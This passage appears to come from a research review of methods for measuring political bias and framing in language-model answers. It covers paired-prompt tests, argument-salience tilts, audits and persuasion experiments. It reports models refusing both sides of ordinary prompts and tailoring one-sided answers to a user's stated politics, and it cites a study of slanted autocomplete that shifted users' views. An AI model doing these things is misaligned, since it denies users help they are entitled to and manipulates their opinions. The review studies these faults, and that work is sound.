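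Some of the unevenness came from rejecting a scenario's premise for only one of the two countries. Qwen3.5-122B did this in 22.3% of the pairs in conflict or tension, for example by calling the events factually wrong. Both Qwen3.5 models also treated the two countries much less evenly when a scenario involved China. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest total, but partly because it often refused both versions, which is even-handed but not useful.

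Two people scored 50 of the pairs without seeing the judge's scores. They agreed closely with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.75) and less with Claude (0.50). However, half of those 50 pairs were chosen to be difficult, and on the randomly chosen half, Claude's agreement with them was 0.69.

The researchers acknowledge that real country names carry historical associations even when the facts are invented, and that a model may find one version of a scenario less plausible than the other. Plausibility should not matter when the prompt states the facts and asks for a legal classification, so the uneven answers are still a fault. But the results are weaker evidence about questions on real wars, where a good answer has to draw on what each country has done.

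### Equal help for both sides

Tests on domestic politics cannot invent the facts so easily, and one solution is to ask mainly whether a model helps both sides equally well. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of this kind with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 mostly American topics. The prompts ask for essays, stories, jokes, analysis and opinions from opposing political perspectives. A Claude model grades the answers on three criteria:

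- even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence in both answers
- opposing perspectives, meaning whether an answer acknowledges the other side, for instance with a "however"
- refusals

In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%). The differences among the top four are small, but Claude, Grok and Llama were tested with their system prompts (standing instructions), while Gemini and GPT-5 had none. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably affect the results.

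The score for opposing perspectives is harder to interpret because it is a share of all answers rather than a comparison within pairs. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in 46% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. A model would score 50% whether it added caveats to every conservative essay and no liberal ones or to half of the essays on each side.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main grader and also graded its own answers. When GPT-5 graded a sample, the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But agreement between models does not prove that their grades are accurate. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request. The two graders differed most on Llama 4.

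More recent Claude models score close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, reports a score of 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, while refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain came from requests for humorous political stories and requests to convince the user of a position. In October, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9% without a system prompt and 99.0% with the one used on its website, up from 86.2% and 95.7% for Sonnet 5.

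Without a system prompt, Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged opposing views slightly less often than Sonnet 5 (41.4% against 45.7%), but on the website it did so more often (60.2% against 52.9%). Even-handedness scores are already at 98% or 99%, which leaves almost no room to distinguish between models. A stricter test would have to assess how the answers are argued as well as how helpful they are.

### Unequal rhetoric

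*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* asks models to argue for and against each subject in 50 pairs of left- and right-coded subjects, such as socialism and capitalism. In one example, GPT-5.5 listed ten harms of Christianity and blamed many of them on the religion, its teachings or its authorities. Asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make "a blanket attack" and offered five shorter points, mostly about governments, extremist movements and particular interpretations.

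Even a clear asymmetry like this one needs interpretation. The pair shows that the model treated the two religions differently, but a comparison of paired prompts cannot establish whether it should have, because that depends on values. Someone could defend the extra care over Islam by arguing that Muslims are a minority in the United States and face more hostility there.

The study scores answers in two ways. For Sentiment Consistency, a judge reads both answers together and labels them as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. The judge looks for differences in how the answers use 38 techniques, including cherry-picking facts, ignoring one side's successes and presenting extreme examples as typical. For Helpfulness Consistency, the judge rates each answer separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful, and the ratings are averaged. Despite its name, this measure does not compare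 the two sides, so a model that fully helped the left and never helped the right would get the same score as one that partially helped both.

The researchers need both measures because a model can easily do well on either one alone. It can be consistent but useless by hedging everything, or helpful by enthusiastically arguing whatever the user asks, though its rhetoric may then be quite different for each side. They also ran the even-handedness test that Anthropic released. The table gives the results for five models, one of them before and after training.

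| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on tests of equal help but poorly on tests of equal rhetoric. The tests use different prompts and scales, so the size of the gap means little, but the results suggest that a model can pass a test of equal help and still argue differently for each side. Sentiment Consistency also doesn't show which side a model favours. A low score could come from consistently favouring the left, or from favouring the left on some subjects and the right on others.

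The researchers trained Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning, in which a judge scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. On prompts about rhetoric, an answer scored highest if it fell midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. The researchers multiplied this score by one for helpfulness, so a balanced answer that avoided the question scored low overall. They scored answers to other prompts on helpfulness alone. About 500 prompts of each type were enough to produce the gains in the table.

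Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge during training and GPT-5.5 during testing, which makes it less likely that the model only learned to produce what one judge scores highly. But both judges used the same list of techniques, so some of the gain in Sentiment Consistency may be specific to that list. The rise in even-handedness from 82% to 98% is better evidence that the training carries over to unfamiliar prompts. That test measures help, though, so it does not independently confirm that the rhetoric improved.

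Instructions alone worked less well. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's published even-handedness instructions, Sentiment Consistency rose but Helpfulness Consistency fell by about as much.

### Slanted questions

People with different politics usually word their requests to a chatbot differently and take different things for granted, so a model that treats matched prompts equally may still give them different answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests this with about 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics. The five versions range from emotionally charged liberal wording, through neutral wording, to charged conservative wording. On immigration, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative version claims that the country is being invaded and asks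 why the military is not at the border.

These are different questions, so a good model would not answer them identically. OpenAI therefore wrote reference answers that follow its own guidelines on objectivity and used them to refine the grading instructions. This reintroduces the outside standard that paired prompts avoid, and the company that makes the models also sets it. GPT-5 thinking, itself one of the models in the test, graded each answer for five faults:

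- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes
- amplifying the slant of the question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- emphasising one perspective when the user has not asked for one side
- refusing without a valid reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, where 0 is no bias. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers scored above 0. Charged liberal prompts produced more bias than charged conservative ones. The most common faults were opinions, one-sided emphasis and amplification.

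OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes recipes, code and everything else people ask for, so the rate among political responses could be higher. If one response in a hundred were political, the same figure would allow for bias in up to 1% of political responses.

*Framing the Narrative*, from September 2026, tests the effects of a user's wording and assumptions separately, using ten models and ten topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. In one experiment, the two versions of a question differ only in a loaded term, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". In another, they start from different premises, such as immigration's pressure on public services or its contribution to growth. The table shows how much the models' stances differed, on a five-point scale, between wording that favoured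 one side and wording that favoured the other.

| | Loaded terms | Loaded premises |
|---|---|---|
| Seven open models, multiple choice | 0.51–1.55 | 0.37–1.26 |
| Seven open models, open text | 0.27–0.92 | 1.02–2.21 |
| Three closed models, multiple choice | 0.16–1.01 | 0.34–0.92 |
| Three closed models, open text | 0.25–0.36 | 0.70–1.79 |

The researchers had predicted that premises and terms would both have larger effects in open text than in multiple choice. Premises did for eight of the ten models, but terms had a larger effect in multiple choice for nine of them. A multiple-choice questionnaire would therefore overstate the effect of a user's vocabulary and understate the effect of the user's assumptions.

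Changing a term sometimes reversed the side a model supported. This happened in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs and 9.8% of open-text pairs for the open models, and in 7.3% and 1.2% for the closed ones. Most of the closed models' reversals came from GPT-6 Luna, which switched sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs. The open-text rates are less certain because they depend on which language model judged the answers. For the open models, they ranged from 7.8% to 20.5%.

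The experiment with terms resembles equivalence framing, but the researchers acknowledge that the paired terms are not strictly equivalent. "Illegal" includes a claim that "undocumented" does not. The multiple-choice experiment with premises has a more serious weakness, because the model rates its agreement with two separate statements. A model could consistently agree both that immigration strains public services and that it helps the economy, but the scoring would count this as a shift in stance.

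The open-text results avoid that problem, but they also measure only stance. If a model's answers opposed deportation whichever term the user chose, but discussed crime after "illegal immigrants" and family life after "undocumented migrants", the stance score would show no effect. Coding the frames in the same pairs of answers would show whether users' wording changes what a model emphasises even when its position stays the same.

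### Flags for one-sided answers

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, from August 2026, comes closer to measuring this. The researchers gave 13 models short invented news items with evidence for both sides. In one, stricter air quality standards lead to a 22% rise in new renewable energy investment and a 12% rise in manufacturers' compliance costs. They kept the item the same and varied whether it came with a description of the user's political group, an opinion from the user, both or neither.

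Three language model judges scored stance and voted on the study's four flags: structural (only one defensible position), selection (one side's case left out), framing (loaded or unevenly hedged wording) and normative (moral judgements beyond the evidence). They had the original news item, so they could check what an answer had left out.

| Information about the user | Structural flag | Selection flag |
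|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 9% |
| Political group | 30% | 20% |
| Opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Both | 49% | 39% |

According to the study, when models adapt their answers to a user's group, the change is hard to notice because the answers still appear balanced. The table only partly supports this claim. Group labels increased the flags less than opinions did, but they still more than doubled the share of answers that omitted one side's case. The prompt asked each model for an opinion in no more than 200 words, so one-sided answers were probably more common than if it had asked for information.

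When users stated an opinion, answers with structural, selection or normative flags tended to have larger shifts in stance, so those flags may add little to the stance score. The researchers do not report the same link for the framing flag. That flag may measure something separate from stance, or the judges may have applied it less reliably. The study's human check covered only stance, so it cannot show which explanation is right. Two of the three judges were also among the 13 models tested.

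### Which criteria measure frames

Several of these studies use the word "framing", but their scores only loosely match frames as media scholars define them. Some scores are close to one of Entman's four functions, while others measure helpfulness, politeness or position.

| Criterion | What it records | Relation to framing |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric coverage, selection flag | Whether one side's case gets less room or none | Selection and emphasis, but only between two sides |
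| Severity | How serious a harm appears | Part of problem definition |
| Attribution | Who appears responsible | Causal interpretation |
| Normative flag | Moral judgements beyond the evidence | Moral evaluation |
| Loaded language, uneven hedging | Choice of words | One way to convey a frame |
| Even-handedness, argumentation, helpfulness, refusals | How well the model does the task | Mostly engagement |
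| Structural flag, personal opinions | Whether the model takes a side | Mostly stance |
| Dismissing or amplifying the user's view | How the model responds to the user | Mostly tone and accommodation |

Sentiment Consistency is hard to place because its 38 techniques span most of these rows. A low score could reflect a difference in emphasis, sourcing or burden of proof, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

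Even the criteria that come closest to measuring framing only measure imbalance between sides. They don't cover which considerations an answer raises, so a balanced answer that discussed clean air only in terms of money could still pass.

Researchers could fill this gap by applying a frame codebook to pairs of answers where the task stays the same, such as answers about scenarios that differ only in the country named. Essays for and against a higher minimum wage would not be a suitable pair, because they ought to stress different things and a difference in their frames is no sign of bias. If a model wrote about a naval blockade mainly as a security measure when one country imposed it, and mainly in terms of hungry civilians when the other did, the frame codes would differ even if both answers reached the same legal conclusion.

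## Measuring which arguments an answer includes, favours and dismisses

The Policy Frames Codebook gives the same economic label to "immigrants pay taxes" and "immigrants use public services". Researchers can tell such arguments apart by listing the specific arguments for and against a proposal and recording how an answer treats each one. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) does this for 28 contested topics, such as cannabis, school uniforms and austerity.

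The list of arguments comes from ArgKP, a dataset in which a professional debater summarised the main arguments on each topic as short claims called key points. ArgKP has 243 key points, 127 in favour of the proposals and 116 against. On capital punishment, five support abolition (e.g. an execution is irreversible) and five oppose it (e.g. the penalty is proportional to the crime).

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan turned each proposal into a neutral question and put it to eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok 4 and Kimi K3. Each model answered every question five times under each of six length conditions: limits of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 1,000 words, and no limit. After 75 refusals were excluded, 6,645 answers remained.

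### Five measures of emphasis

A judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, recorded whether each answer asserted, dismissed or did not mention each argument on that topic's list. An answer dismisses an argument if it raises the point only to counter it, for instance by conceding that uniforms limit self-expression but immediately adding that pupils can express themselves in other ways.

Coverage is the share of the listed arguments that a model asserts:

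inclusion rate = runs in which the model asserts the argument / all runs

coverage = average inclusion rate over a topic's arguments, averaged over topics

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan measured an argument's priority by whether the model still asserts it when answers get shorter. They used the four shortest length limits and put each argument in one of four tiers. An argument is core (3 points) if the model asserts it in at least three of five runs at every limit, contextual (2) if it reaches that level at only some limits, marginal (1) if it appears but never reaches that level, and absent (0) if the model never asserts it. For example, an argument that appears in every 200-word answer but in only one of the five 50-word answers is contextual.

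Elaboration is the share of an answer's words that an argument receives. If one phrase serves several arguments, they split its words equally:

S = words that express only this argument + Σ (length of shared phrase / number of arguments sharing it)

λ = S / total words in the answer

Suppose a 150-word answer on the minimum wage has 12 words that express only the argument about job losses, and a 6-word phrase that supports both that argument and one about prices. Half of the phrase's words count towards each argument, so for job losses S = 12 + 6/2 = 15 and λ = 15/150 = 0.10, which means the job-loss argument makes up 10% of the answer.

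Position records which side's argument comes first. Assertion asymmetry shows whether dismissals favour one side:

assertion asymmetry = balance of space among asserted arguments − balance among all arguments raised

If an answer gives each side 30 words but uses 10 of one side's words on points it dismisses, the two sides have equal space by total word count, but the balance is 30 to 20 when the dismissed points are excluded.

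To combine results across topics, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan placed the two sides of each debate on a social axis (libertarian or authoritarian) and an economic axis (left or right). Two language models suggested placements, and the researchers kept and checked those that matched. Nineteen topics are on the social axis and nine are on the economic one. Arguments for legalising cannabis count as libertarian, and arguments for austerity count as right-wing.

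The tilt is the difference between the two poles. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan describe it as an average in which one pole counts as positive and the other as negative. Their elaboration tilts are too large to be plain averages of λ, though, so they apparently divided by the total:

tilt = (total for one pole − total for the other) / (total for both)

The list has slightly more libertarian than authoritarian arguments (89 to 83) and more left than right ones (41 to 36). A model that treated every argument alike would therefore have a tilt of +0.040 on the social axis and +0.063 on the economic axis, which is the baseline.

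### Libertarian and left leans

| Model | Priority, social | Priority, economic | Elaboration, social | Elaboration, economic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.040 | 0.063 | 0.040 | 0.063 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.242 | 0.118 | 0.153 | 0.254 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.362 | 0.179 | 0.215 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4o | 0.345 | 0.220 | 0.316 | 0.436 |
| Grok 4 | 0.301 | 0.089 | 0.225 | 0.161 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.270 | 0.222 | 0.181 | 0.343 |
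| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.291 | 0.237 | 0.294 | 0.341 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.312 | 0.209 | 0.201 | 0.317 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.314 | 0.162 | 0.238 | 0.265 |

Every model gave more priority and more space to libertarian and left arguments than the baseline predicted. The average elaboration tilt was +0.23 on the social axis, so libertarian arguments got roughly 62% of the space given to listed arguments. On the economic axis it was +0.31, so left arguments got roughly 66%. Coverage also leaned libertarian and left of the baseline, except in Grok 4's answers on the economic axis, where the tilt was about +0.015, which is left of zero but below the baseline.

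Grok 4's other economic results are also close to the baseline, given how much they varied from run to run. The remaining models' leans are larger than that variation. But the published error estimates come from the five runs and do not account for the choice of topics, which could have changed the results. Only nine topics determine the economic results, and three of them are proposals to subsidise journalism, space exploration and vocational education.

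The first argument was libertarian in 62.5% of answers on social topics and left-wing in 57.3% of answers on economic topics. The economic figure is weak evidence of a lean, because the left supports the proposal on six of the nine economic topics, so a model that always began with the case in favour would give a left-wing argument first 67% of the time. On the social topics, the same order would put a libertarian argument first only 53% of the time, so it cannot fully explain the 62.5%.

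Models also dismissed their opening argument more often when it was authoritarian (9.6%) than when it was libertarian (2.0%). Across whole answers, leaving out dismissed arguments made the social balance more libertarian for all eight models, by 0.07 on average. It moved the economic balance 0.03 to the left on average, but slightly to the right for Claude and Grok 4.

No model asserted more than 58.4% of the listed arguments on average, even with a limit of 1,000 words. Claude covered more than Grok 4 at that limit mainly because it wrote 881 words on average and Grok 4 wrote 280. Among answers of similar length, the models covered similar shares of the arguments.

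The judge seems reliable at finding arguments. Two people independently coded 200 pairs of an answer and an argument. Their kappa was 0.90 and 0.89 with the judge, and 0.85 with each other. Coders rarely agree this well on frames. Agreement was probably higher here because a coder only had to decide whether an answer expresses one stated claim. Dismissals were harder, and the two people agreed on only 78% of the cases that the judge had labelled as dismissed. For the word counts, people reviewed the judge's work instead of doing their own, which is an easier test to pass, and they accepted it for 88% to 89% of sentences.

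### Whether the lean goes beyond stance

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan present their results as extending earlier findings about stated positions to emphasis. The lean they found is in the same direction as most Political Compass results, but it would also be if a model's emphasis simply followed its stance.

Many of the answers took positions. The judge also labelled each sentence by its function, and called it editorial if it committed the answer to a course of action, including a compromise. The share of words in editorial sentences ranged from 10.2% for Grok 4 to 23.0% for Qwen3.7-Plus. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan did not separately analyse the answers that took no side, so their study does not establish that measuring framing adds information beyond measuring stated position.

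Across the eight models in their published figures, the share of editorial words has almost no rank correlation with the elaboration tilt (about 0.05 on the social axis and 0.02 on the economic one). GPT-4o, for example, had one of the smaller editorial shares, at 12.5%, and the largest elaboration tilt on both axes. But the editorial share correlates strongly with assertion asymmetry, at about 0.8 on the social axis and 0.9 on the economic one. This hints that dismissing the other side's arguments may be largely part of taking a position, while giving the two sides uneven space may be partly independent of it.

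Eight models are too few to settle this, and the editorial share measures how much a model takes sides but not which side it takes. The researchers have released their data, so someone could test the idea directly by recalculating the tilts for answers without editorial sentences.

The tilts also don't show which arguments an answer uses, which is much of what makes a list of arguments useful for studying frames. On cannabis, the list includes the claims that legalisation is financially beneficial and that people should be free to do what they want with their own bodies. An answer that used the financial argument and one that used the freedom argument would get the same libertarian score if they gave those arguments the same space. The underlying data records which arguments each model used, so researchers could check whether models with the same tilt use the same arguments.

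### The Washington Post's audit

A simpler test is to check only which side's arguments appear in an answer. Schaul (2026) did this for The Washington Post in June, in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, by putting political questions from an earlier Dartmouth and Stanford study to six models and limiting each answer to 30 words. Schaul then recorded by hand whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

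GPT-5.5 presented only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that the share of left-only answers was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya (the model of the right-wing platform Gab), 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini presented both sides in the other 93% of its answers, including on whether the United States should conquer territory for resources.

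Schaul asked each question five times and had another model categorise the answers. That model agreed with the hand coding in 98% of cases. But Google and OpenAI said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how most people use Claude.

The 30-word limit is an obvious weakness. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication that removed the restrictions one at a time. The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

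| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the style instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The last row includes only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This removes the question about conquest, on which opposition is weak evidence of left-wing bias. The filter is reasonable, but it changes what the test measures, so the fall from 34.0% to 15.8% does not show that the models became more balanced.

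One style instruction was "Do not give the essay a title". The replication found signs that the word "essay" encouraged models to argue for one side, although the differences were within the margin of error. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan used the same instruction in all six of their length conditions. If the word has this effect, their models took sides more often than in an ordinary conversation, and the prompt may explain some of the models' tendency to emphasise one side.

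The replication also shows why the presence of both sides is a weak test of balance. Two other models rescored the answers to the remaining questions. They rated 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers as showing at least some preference for the left, but only 21.1% as failing to present right-leaning arguments substantively, so many of its answers included both sides and favoured one. For Claude, 29.5% of answers showed a leftward preference, and all of those still considered the right's arguments properly. However, a preference could be a stated conclusion or uneven emphasis, so these scores do not separate framing from stance either.

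### Coverage of the range of reasonable views

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how many distinct views an answer represents, so it does not assume that an issue has two sides, as sorting arguments into left and right does. The Overton window is the range of views that people treat as reasonable in public debate. An answer is fully pluralistic in this sense if it represents every view in that range.

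The researchers identified viewpoints from participants' votes rather than from a fixed list of arguments. They recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each person three of 60 questions. For each question, participants wrote their own view, rated how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. Software grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer counted as representing a viewpoint if that group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5.

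coverage = viewpoints represented / all viewpoints found

The OvertonScore is a model's average coverage over all questions. On a gun control question, the software found six viewpoints. An answer that represented only supporters of stricter laws (61% of participants) and people with one mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33. A weighted version, which weights each viewpoint by how many participants hold it, gives about 0.66. OpenAI's o4-mini got these scores, and the other seven models represented none of the viewpoints.

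The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. The best answers from all eight models combined covered only 0.69 of the viewpoints. These models are now old, so their low scores are weak evidence about current models.

Finding viewpoints from people's votes avoids relying on one debater's list, but some of the resulting groups are tiny. About 60 people answered each question. On defunding the police, the software found 17 viewpoints, an average of fewer than four people each. On diversity programmes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet represented one of the four viewpoints, so it scored 0.25, but its weighted score was 0.017, which corresponds to a single participant. The weighted score is more informative when groups are this small.

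Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared seven models' pluralism scores on the 15 political questions with ratings of political slant from the Dartmouth and Stanford study. More pluralistic models tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between pluralism and neutrality, though with only seven models this could easily be chance. Still, the two qualities can conflict, because a bland centrist answer may strike readers as neutral while leaving out most people's views.

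This benchmark records whether people who hold a view feel that an answer represents it. It does not record where the view appears, how many words it gets or which considerations support it, so it does not measure emphasis directly.

### Dependence on the argument list

A fixed list allows models to be compared on the same terms, but the results depend on how the debater who wrote it divided up the issue. Three of the five arguments against austerity in ArgKP are that it prolongs recessions, lowers growth and reduces job creation. A short passage on how austerity weakens the economy could count as three left-wing arguments. If the debater had combined them, the same passage would count once, and the model's coverage and priority would lean less to the left. Elaboration is less sensitive to this because it splits shared words between arguments instead of counting them several times.

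The list also determines what counts as an omission. When an answer made a point outside the list, the judge did not count those words toward either side's space. For example, the list on nuclear weapons has only two arguments for abolition and one against, so many sensible answers would include points that it lacks. That topic did not affect the tilts, because it is not on either axis.

The axis labels also need careful interpretation, because a libertarian tilt is not the same as a tilt towards Democrats. Arguments for gun rights and homeschooling count as libertarian, as do arguments for legalising prostitution and closing the Guantánamo Bay detention camp, and American conservatives often support the first two positions. Results for individual topics would be more informative than the average.

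### Whether both sides should get equal space

The baseline in the argument salience study treats every argument on the list as equally deserving of emphasis. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan acknowledge that they measure only how models distribute emphasis, not whether the emphasised arguments are sound. They do not treat the tilts as absolute measures of bias.

Some of the listed arguments contradict each other on matters of fact. ArgKP includes the claim that the death penalty saves the state money and the claim that it wastes resources. It also includes the claims that executions prevent crime and that they fail to deter it. An answer based on the evidence for a particular country might reasonably give more space to one claim in each pair. On women in combat, one argument is that women cannot overcome "physical/emotional/mental barriers". Equal treatment would require answers to assert this as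 readily as they assert that women should serve if they pass the tests.

*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of types of media bias, defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. It traces the problem to journalists who cover verifiable facts using a rule that suits opinions. The Decoder makes a similar objection to The Washington Post's audit, noting that some of the right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. The LessWrong replication gives tariffs as an example, since the evidence that they tend to be harmful was once a standard Republican argument.

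The case for equal space is stronger when people disagree about values. Stray and colleagues defend balance only on questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and not on whether the climate is changing. They cite John Stuart Mill's advice to engage with opposing views in their most persuasive form. In their study, readers' approval was on average less than 10% lower for an answer with one short paragraph for each side than for an answer that argued only for their own side. They also object to rewarding coverage without limit, as the OvertonScore does, because adding one group's view can reduce another group's approval and longer answers are harder to read.

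But policy questions rarely involve values alone. A carbon tax raises factual questions about emissions and prices as well as moral ones about fairness to poorer households. Some critics also reject the even split for value questions. Schaul reports that many scholars think a middle position is itself political and tends to benefit the stronger side.

It makes more sense to apply deference to evidence to factual claims and equal space to value claims than to apply either standard to a whole answer. Researchers could sort the listed arguments into these two groups before calculating how far each group leans to one side. A lean among the factual claims might reflect the evidence, but researchers would have to check each claim to find out. A lean among the value claims would be harder to defend by citing evidence. For example, if a model repeatedly gave more space to the view that the death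 penalty is wrong in principle than to the view that it is acceptable for the worst crimes, no fact about deterrence or cost could justify the difference.

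## Whether readers notice framing in model answers and are moved by it

Uneven emphasis in a model's answers matters more if it affects readers. They might notice it and trust the model less, or they might change their opinions, with or without noticing. Researchers need to measure noticing and persuasion separately, because an answer can persuade people whether it seems fair or obviously slanted.

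### Experiments with news frames

In *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (1997), Nelson, Clawson and Oxley showed participants one of two local news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One presented the rally as a free speech issue, and the other as a disruption of public order. People who watched the free speech story were more willing to tolerate the Klan. The frames seem to have worked by changing how much importance people gave to public order. They did not change how easily the ideas of free speech and public order came to mind, which supports Cacciatore and colleagues' view that framing differs from priming.

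Each participant saw only one frame, but people who follow a public debate usually encounter several. In 2004, the political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault tested how people respond to two opposing frames presented together. One issue was again a rally by an extreme group. The frames largely cancelled each other out, and people took positions closer to their existing values.

Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in 2007 that the outcome also depends on how strong the frames are. As *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) summarises their account, a strong frame raises a consideration that comes readily to mind and seems relevant and persuasive. Strong frames beat weak ones when the two compete, and seeing a strong frame once can outweigh seeing a weak one repeatedly.

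A frame may also work better when its source shares the audience's identity. Hartman and Weber (2009), in *Who Said What?*, concluded that this match is important, but their results were mixed when people saw competing frames at the same time. A chatbot that credits one argument to conservatives and another to liberals could produce similar effects.

### Competing frames in a two-sided answer

These findings suggest that framing will usually have less effect in an answer that presents both sides than in a one-sided answer. But an answer can give both sides equal space and still pair a strong frame with a weak one. Ghafouri and Ferrara class free speech and physical safety as strong frames in the debate over whether a university should host a controversial speaker, and the university's reputation as a weak one. If an answer spent 50 words on free speech as a reason to host the speaker and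 50 on reputation as a reason not to, a word count like the one in the argument salience study would show balance, but readers would probably find the case for hosting more convincing.

The two sides may also share a frame, as when both argue about the minimum wage in economic terms. Research on opposing frames gives no reason to expect this shared emphasis to cancel out, because no other frame competes with it. It could make readers treat the minimum wage as mainly an economic question without moving them towards either side, so an experiment that measured only their position would miss the effect.

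### The slant people see in model answers

In the Dartmouth and Stanford study that supplied The Washington Post's questions, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tested whether people see political slant in models' answers. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans then made 180,126 evaluations, comparing anonymous answers head to head.

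Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived lean, four times that of Google's. Average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

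The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. Participants then saw less slant, especially if they were Republicans, and rated the answers as better. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models.

Agreement between the parties makes it less likely that people were labeling any answer they disliked as biased. But the study doesn't show whether they noticed framing, because many answers openly took a side. In Harrison's example, the answer from an Alibaba model was that the death penalty should be abolished because it allows no second chance, with no mention of victims' families or deterrence. Participants saw this answer as left-leaning, but they could have been reacting to its conclusion, its omissions or both.

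The neutrality prompt has the same problem because it changed stance, choice of arguments and tone together, and any of these could have reduced the perceived slant. One neutral answer from a Google model, for example, presented strong arguments for both sides, and neutral answers in general used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often.

Seeing two answers side by side probably also made omissions easier to notice. Most chatbot users would see only one answer, and someone who reads only the Alibaba model's has to think of deterrence without help. Stray and colleagues' study offers better evidence that people can notice a frame, since some participants objected to the use of cost-benefit analysis on moral problems. These were individual comments, though, and don't show how common the reaction is.

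Perceived slant is also an imperfect guide to whether an answer is fair because, as Hall points out, readers may see a factually correct answer as biased and an incorrect one as neutral. In 2025, Hall said that AI could not yet predict users' perceptions accurately. If this is still true, a slant score from an LLM judge cannot replace ratings from readers.

### Slanted writing suggestions

In two experiments published in March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues tested whether writing assistants change people's opinions. More than 2,500 participants wrote short essays on issues such as the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons. Some wrote alone, and others received autocomplete suggestions from a model that the researchers had instructed to favour one side.

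Participants who saw biased auto-complete suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The shift also appeared among people who had not accepted any suggestions. About three-quarters of the participants with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them afterwards did not reduce the shift.

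This is good evidence that slanted text can influence people who do not recognise the slant. It is weaker evidence about framing, because the suggestions took sides. When a participant typed "In my view", one suggestion continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. That sentence uses a constitutional frame, but it states a position that a stance score would already detect. Participants were also writing their own opinions, which may affect them differently from reading an answer.

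### Covert and open arguments from a chatbot

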